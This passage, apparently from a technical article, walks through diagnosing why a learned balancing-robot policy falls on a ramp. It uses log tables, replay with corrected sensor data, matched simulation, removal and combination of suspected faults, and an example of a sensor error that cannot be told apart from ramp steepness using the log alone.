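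The second policy had also received more training and a reward for actions with a low predicted risk of collision, so practice with rescues may not explain all of the improvement. The manoeuvres themselves were also dangerous. Compared with driving without the rescue program, the policy trained with it had 155% to 607% more collisions, depending on the scene.

### Diagnosing a fall on a slope

Suppose the balancing robot drives across a flat floor, reaches a ramp and falls. The ramp tips it another 0.5 degrees at each step. The engineers don't know that a knock has left the tilt sensor reading 4 degrees too low, or that a weak battery limits the motors to 1 degree per step instead of 2. The policy still commands −0.6 times the reading.

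On the floor, the robot settles at a lean of 4.8 degrees, which the sensor reports as 0.8. The following happens on the ramp:

| Step | True lean | Reading | Command | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 0.80 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 5.30 | 1.30 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 1.55 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| 3 | 5.68 | 1.68 | −1.01 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 2.32 | −1.39 | −1.00 |
| 25 | 10.49 | 6.49 | −3.90 | −1.00 |

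Once the robot leans more than 5 degrees on the ramp, the lean grows by more than 1 degree per step, which is more than the motors can correct. The fall is therefore unavoidable from step 1, although the robot doesn't pass its 10-degree limit until step 25. To prevent it, a monitor would have had to change the first command on the ramp. An engineer who looks only at the end of the log sees motors at their limit and may blame them alone.

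Comparing commanded with executed actions shows that the motors carried out the first three commands exactly, including the one that made the fall unavoidable. A mismatch at step 0 would have pointed to an actuator fault. The motors could still have contributed to the fall if they had too little strength in reserve.

Next, the engineers replay the log with corrected sensor data. They need an independent measurement of the lean, for example from a video of the fall. Given the true lean of 4.8 degrees at step 0, the policy commands −2.88 instead of −0.48. Even with the motors limited to −1, the next lean would have been 4.78 degrees, from which the robot could recover. Such a large change in the command suggests that the sensor caused the fault. If the command had hardly changed, the engineers would have had to look for another cause. The replay can't show what would have happened afterwards,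 because a different command at step 0 leads to states that aren't in the log.

To find the cause of the fall, the engineers need a simulator matched to the robot, with the measured ramp, sensor error and motor limit. The simulator should first reproduce the fall. If the simulated robot stays up, the simulator is missing something that contributed to the fall. If the robot falls in the matched simulator but not in the one used for training, some difference between the two contributed. The engineers can then remove one condition at a time and check whether the robot still falls.

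| Simulated conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Ramp, sensor error and weak motors | Falls at step 25 |
| Sensor corrected | Settles at 1.0° |
| Motors at full strength | Settles at 5.8° |
| Flat floor | Settles at 4.8° |

The engineers should also check how often training included ramps and leans near 5 degrees, though a low count alone proves little. In this case, the replay showed that the policy corrects strongly at the true lean, so missing data were not the problem. If the correction had been weak and the training data had contained few such states, the engineers could have added more of them, retrained the policy and checked whether the falls stopped. For policies that learned from demonstrations, Agia uses influence functions, which estimate how much each demonstration contributed to a success or failure.

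Finally, they can retrain the policy with new seeds and test each version under the same conditions. If only one policy in ten falls, the cause may be an unlucky training run, but if all ten fall, the failures probably share a cause, such as the sensor, the motors, the training data or the training method. Here, every policy with a correction factor k between 0.5 and 0.7 would fall.

### When several causes combine

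Repairing either the sensor or the motors would have prevented this fall. A policy with k = 1.2 would also have prevented it, since it keeps the robot at 4.8 degrees on the ramp despite both faults. It is best to repair the sensor first because that leaves by far the largest margin.

Removing one cause at a time can also mislead. Suppose the sensor reads 8 degrees too low and the motors can deliver only 0.4 degrees per step. The robot still falls with a perfect sensor, because the motors can't offset the ramp's push of 0.5 degrees per step. It also falls with full-strength motors, because the sensor error makes it lean more than 10 degrees. An engineer who tests each repair separately would wrongly rule out both faults.

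To avoid this, engineers can also start with a fault-free simulated robot and add the suspected faults one by one, then in combination. Five suspected faults give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and each needs many runs on a noisy machine.

### What the log alone can't show

All these tests start from a list of suspects and need information from outside the log, such as the video. Working back from the log alone to an unknown source of shift is the problem that Wibowo and colleagues leave open, and in some cases it is impossible without a further measurement or experiment. With the sensor reading y = x − 4 and an executed action u, the robot on the ramp follows

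y(t+1) = 1.1 y(t) + u(t) + 0.9

A robot with a perfect sensor follows exactly the same equation if it is on a steeper ramp that tips it by 0.9 degrees at each step. The logged readings and actions fit both explanations equally well, however long the log is, so they can't show whether the robot needs a new sensor or has nothing wrong with it.

The engineers can tell the two cases apart by turning the robot around on the ramp. This reverses the ramp's push relative to the robot but leaves the sensor error unchanged. The constant in the equation then changes from 0.9 to −0.9 if the sensor is perfect, or to −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 if it is faulty.
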